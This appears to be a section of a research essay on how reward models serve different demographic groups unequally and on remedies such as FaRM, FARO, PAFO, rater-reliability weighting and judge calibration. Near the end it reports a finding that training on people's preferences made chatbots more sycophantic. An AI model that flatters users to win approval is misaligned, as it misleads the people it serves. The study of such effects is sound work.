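A gap between groups can narrow because the model gets worse for everyone, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a reward model predicts one group's preferences correctly 70% of the time and another's 60%. If we reverse a random fifth of its predictions, the rates fall to 62% and 56%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, almost the same proportional drop as under FaRM.

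Levelling down probably doesn't fully explain why FaRM narrowed the gap between groups. Li and colleagues write that agreement rose for groups the models had served badly and fell slightly for some others, often majorities. But the Llama-based model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing, averaged over the four standard tests. If its agreement with PRISM participants fell in the same proportion, levelling down would explain at most half of the reduction in its gap. Researchers who test such a remedy should publish each group's agreement rate before and after, because the gap can shrink whether agreement rises for badly served groups or falls for the others.

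FaRM also equalizes rewards, which is the wrong target if the goal is equal prediction. Suppose a question about living together before marriage has two answers, one written as a Muslim and one as a non-religious person. 80% of Muslim users prefer the first, 80% of non-religious users prefer the second, and the original model scores the second higher. The model then agrees with non-religious users 80% of the time and with Muslim users 20% of the time. Giving both answers equal rewards brings both rates to 50%, so agreement rises 30 percentage points for Muslim users and falls 30 points for non-religious users.

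Now suppose 80% of both groups prefer the second answer because it is clearer. The original model agrees with both groups 80% of the time, and giving the two answers equal rewards lowers both rates to 50% without closing any gap. FaRM can't distinguish this case from the previous one because its training data contain no choices by members of either group. Like within-group norming, it removes a difference in scores regardless of how much of that difference is justified.

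*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit on predictions instead. Its method, FARO, calculates each group's average for the probability that the model gives to the response people chose, and penalises differences between these averages that exceed a set tolerance. When the groups are made up of users, this is close to a direct limit on the agreement gap. FARO still trains the model to predict choices, which discourages levelling down but doesn't rule it out, particularly if one group's choices are noisier.

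The method's guarantee is weak for small groups. One part of the gap that could remain shrinks with the square root of the number of examples from the smallest group. Ignoring an unknown constant, that part is about 0.15 with 140 independent pairs, roughly the number PRISM's three Sikh participants supplied, and 0.015 with 14,000.

In a test on census data about employment, FARO cut the gap between groups' average predictions from 0.037 to 0.007, and accuracy was slightly higher than without it. Choi and colleagues also report less biased and less harmful output from language models. Neither result measures how well a reward model predicts the choices of different groups of users.

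### Ignoring the group named in the prompt

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and change how the chatbot learns from it. Demir and colleagues tried this in October 2026, after finding that a leading reward model favoured white and male prompts. It gave the same response a higher reward under the white prompt in 69% of race comparisons and under the male prompt in 74% of gender comparisons.

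They first sorted their 2,582 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic word should matter, under a policy developed with domain experts. A language model applied the policy and classed 1,737 pairs as invariant, meaning that both versions deserve the same advice in the same tone, as with cooking instructions. This step resembles sensitivity review and depends just as much on the reviewers' judgement.

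Ordinary reinforcement learning on the invariant pairs made a small chatbot more helpful but less even-handed. LLM judges rated whether its responses gave the same advice, assumed the same ability, used a neutral tone, and avoided needless remarks about the user's group. All four ratings fell during training.

Demir and colleagues compared four ways to prevent this:

1. Penalising differences in the chatbot's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. The two responses began alike but drifted apart, and the chatbot inserted short demographic phrases.
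2. Averaging each response's rewards under the two prompts. A response with rewards of 10 and 2 then beats one with 5 and 5, so uneven responses can still win. The chatbot added whole paragraphs of unwanted commentary.
3. Pushing the average rewards for the two prompts together. Rewards for different prompts have no common scale, so this can correct a difference that isn't in the responses.
4. Comparing both sets of responses under the same prompt. For example, the method takes the responses to the male prompt, changes "he" to "she" and so on, and scores them under the female prompt alongside the responses written for it.

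The LLM judges rated the fourth method highest, and it reduced reward on other prompts only slightly. It also kept the chatbot's answers good on prompts where the group should matter. But all four methods only slowed the growth of bias, and with each of them the chatbot was still less even-handed than it was before reinforcement learning.

This remedy can't close an agreement gap, because the reward model's scores don't change. It could also conflict with users' preferences. If women and men want different advice on a prompt classed as invariant, a chatbot that treats them alike will suit one group less well.

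### Who counts as a reliable rater?

For a benchmark, the equivalent of removing exam questions with differential item functioning (DIF) would be removing prompts on which groups disagree. This mostly hides the disagreement, because users will still ask about care homes after a prompt about them is removed, whereas students no longer face a removed exam question. Screening is useful for finding badly worded prompts, and auditors should report which prompts they remove.

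*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) combines a kind of screening with weights for raters. Its method assumes that every comparison has a hidden true preference. It alternates between estimating the true preferences from the raters' votes and estimating each rater's reliability from how often their votes match those estimates. It then drops comparisons it classifies as ties and gives less weight to contested ones. On MultiPref, the dataset labeled by experts and crowdworkers, the method classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting.

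A rater with unusual but stable tastes looks unreliable under this method. Suppose most raters match the consensus 85% of the time, while a minority consistently disagrees with it on 40% of comparisons. The minority raters match the consensus 60% of the time, so their reliability is 0.60, the same as for someone who chooses at random on 80% of comparisons and follows the consensus on the rest.

If we leave out ties, each vote counts as log(r / (1 − r)), where r is the rater's reliability, which gives 1.73 for a majority rater and 0.41 for a minority rater. When one majority rater disagrees with three minority raters, the three votes add up to only 1.22, so the method selects the majority rater's preference. The comparison is still used in training, with about 62% of the weight of a unanimous one.

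Judging reliability by consensus can suppress a minority's preferences, although giving contested comparisons less weight softens the effect. Raters who label few comparisons also risk being discounted. Huang and colleagues found that most MultiPref raters with very low reliability scores had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. Estimating a separate consensus for each group, or measuring reliability by whether people repeat their own choices, would avoid suppressing minority preferences.

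The method did improve the language models trained with it. For example, one model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. But a language model judges that benchmark, so the gain doesn't show whether minority raters would like the responses better.

### Separate models and user information

The strongest evidence for any remedy comes from Zhao and colleagues, who compared several on the same two datasets, DSP and Personal-LLM. In DSP, three rare preference styles each belong to 5% of users. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the users' choices.

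| Training method | DSP, rare | DSP, common | Personal-LLM, rare | Personal-LLM, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 31.5% | 78.8% | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| User information added | 69.7% | 78.4% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| User information, with extra weight on rare preferences | 72.7% | 76.4% | 73.3% | 90.1% |
| Further training on rare preferences only | 82.7% | 49.4% | 86.7% | 74.5% |
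| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 91.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from user information, which consisted of a set of numbers the model learned for each user and examples of the user's past choices. This information raised accuracy for rare preferences on DSP by 38 points. Its form matters, though, because two other methods of personalising the reward model left accuracy for users with rare preferences at 31% and 34%.

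A separate model for the minority predicted its preferences best, but on DSP that model did no better than guessing for everyone else. PAFO avoids this by training a single model to reproduce the predictions of such specialist models, and it requires users' group labels only during training. However, the single model lost about 8 of the 13 points that the DSP specialist had gained for the minority.

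Demographic information helps predict someone's preferences much less than a record of their choices does. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, adding it to a judge's prompt made predictions more accurate for majority groups and less accurate for minority groups. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that judges given users' demographics correctly predicted 53% to 54% of choices in the PRISM dataset, while a reward model fine-tuned on the dataset predicted 63%.

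People may not need a model of their own if the training data are varied enough. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found that returning participants preferred a chatbot trained on everyone's PRISM ratings to both a generic chatbot and one whose prompt described the participant. Tuning to the individual added only a little.

### Corrections from a small human sample

An LLM judge can learn from examples of a person's judgments without retraining. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators make 4,200 judgments of which response was more helpful or less harmful, with "neutral" as a third option. The researchers then put up to eight of an annotator's past judgments into a judge's prompt and asked the judge to predict new ones. Some prompts also included the annotator's spoken explanations, or a log of their clicks and reading times.

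The recommended setup used eight examples with explanations. It raised accuracy from 48% to 58% on harmlessness and from 50% to 56% on helpfulness, where guessing would score 33%. Logs of clicks often made predictions worse. Explanations helped most, but they took about five times as long to collect as the logs.

Part of this gain is easy to get without a judge, because always guessing an annotator's most frequent answer did about as well as the judges did on average. The method was also less accurate for annotators who often disagreed with the others, and they are the people who most need it. When annotators departed from the consensus, the judges predicted their answer only 36% to 37% of the time. A judge that followed the consensus would have got none of these right, but random guessing would have done almost as well as the judges did.

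A small human sample can also correct a judge that labels training data. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use the judge's labels on a large set of comparisons and human labels on a small part of it. On that small part, they can see how the judge's labels distort the training updates, and subtract some of the distortion everywhere. Subtracting all of it would remove the bias but add noise from the small sample. When the judge has labelled a very large set, the best share to subtract is

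a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the distortion, S is the noise in the human labels that the judge's labels can't predict, and n is the number of human labels.

The method worked well overall. When people labelled 5% of the comparisons and a small reward model that agreed with people 82% of the time labelled the rest, the trained reward model was 76% accurate. Accuracy was 66% with human labels alone and 71% when both kinds were simply pooled. Even a labeller that agreed with people no more often than chance raised accuracy to 71%. Its labels add no information, so some of the improvement must come from something else.

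Frankel and colleagues corrected the judge towards one shared standard. Applying the same formula to each group separately would favour large groups. Suppose B² is 0.01 and S is 1 for both a large group and a small one. If the large group has 1,000 human labels, its best share is 0.91, which leaves 9% of the judge's bias. If the small group has 50, its best share is 0.33, which leaves 67% of the bias, even though both shares minimise total error.

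A simpler approach is to calibrate the judge with the regression used to audit it. Correcting only a group's slope would improve the predicted probabilities but wouldn't change which response the judge prefers, so the agreement rate would stay the same. Correcting for a tilt can change the preferred response, and therefore the agreement rate. In the earlier example, where one group liked long responses and the other liked short ones, adding each group's weight on length would raise agreement from 65% to 77% for both groups, and the gap between them would stay at zero.

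### What group-specific scores cost

To apply a group's correction, a developer has to know which group a user belongs to. Asking is intrusive, and guessing from names or writing style will sometimes be wrong. PAFO doesn't use group labels once the model is in use, but it relies on a user's history, which new users don't have. Participants in *PRISM-X* were more favourable to systems that ask about their preferences than to systems that infer those preferences from demographics or past chats.

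Members of a group also disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of a group prefers short answers, while the single model favours long ones. Switching to a model for the group raises agreement from 40% to 60% on pairs of short and long answers. But the members who prefer long answers, whose choices the single model predicted correctly, now get wrong predictions because of a group they belong to. Using each person's own data avoids this stereotyping, but the samples are very small. *EXACT* (2026) tested personal reward models for ten PRISM participants with about 20 pairs each, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 59%, depending on the underlying language model. According to *Drift* (2025), even 50 examples per person are too few for a trustworthy personal reward model.

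Giving each group its own judge also removes the common standard. One chatbot may rank first for one group and third for another, and someone has to decide how much each group counts. Some standards, such as factual accuracy, shouldn't vary between groups. If many members of a group prefer a false claim about vaccines, a model that predicts their choices well will reward the claim. Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's preferences, whether pooled or individual, made chatbots more sycophantic, because people reward flattery in short tests.

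A developer could keep one shared score for accuracy and safety and let group or personal information affect only matters of taste, such as length and tone. Someone would still have to decide which prompts are matters of taste, and groups may disagree about that too.
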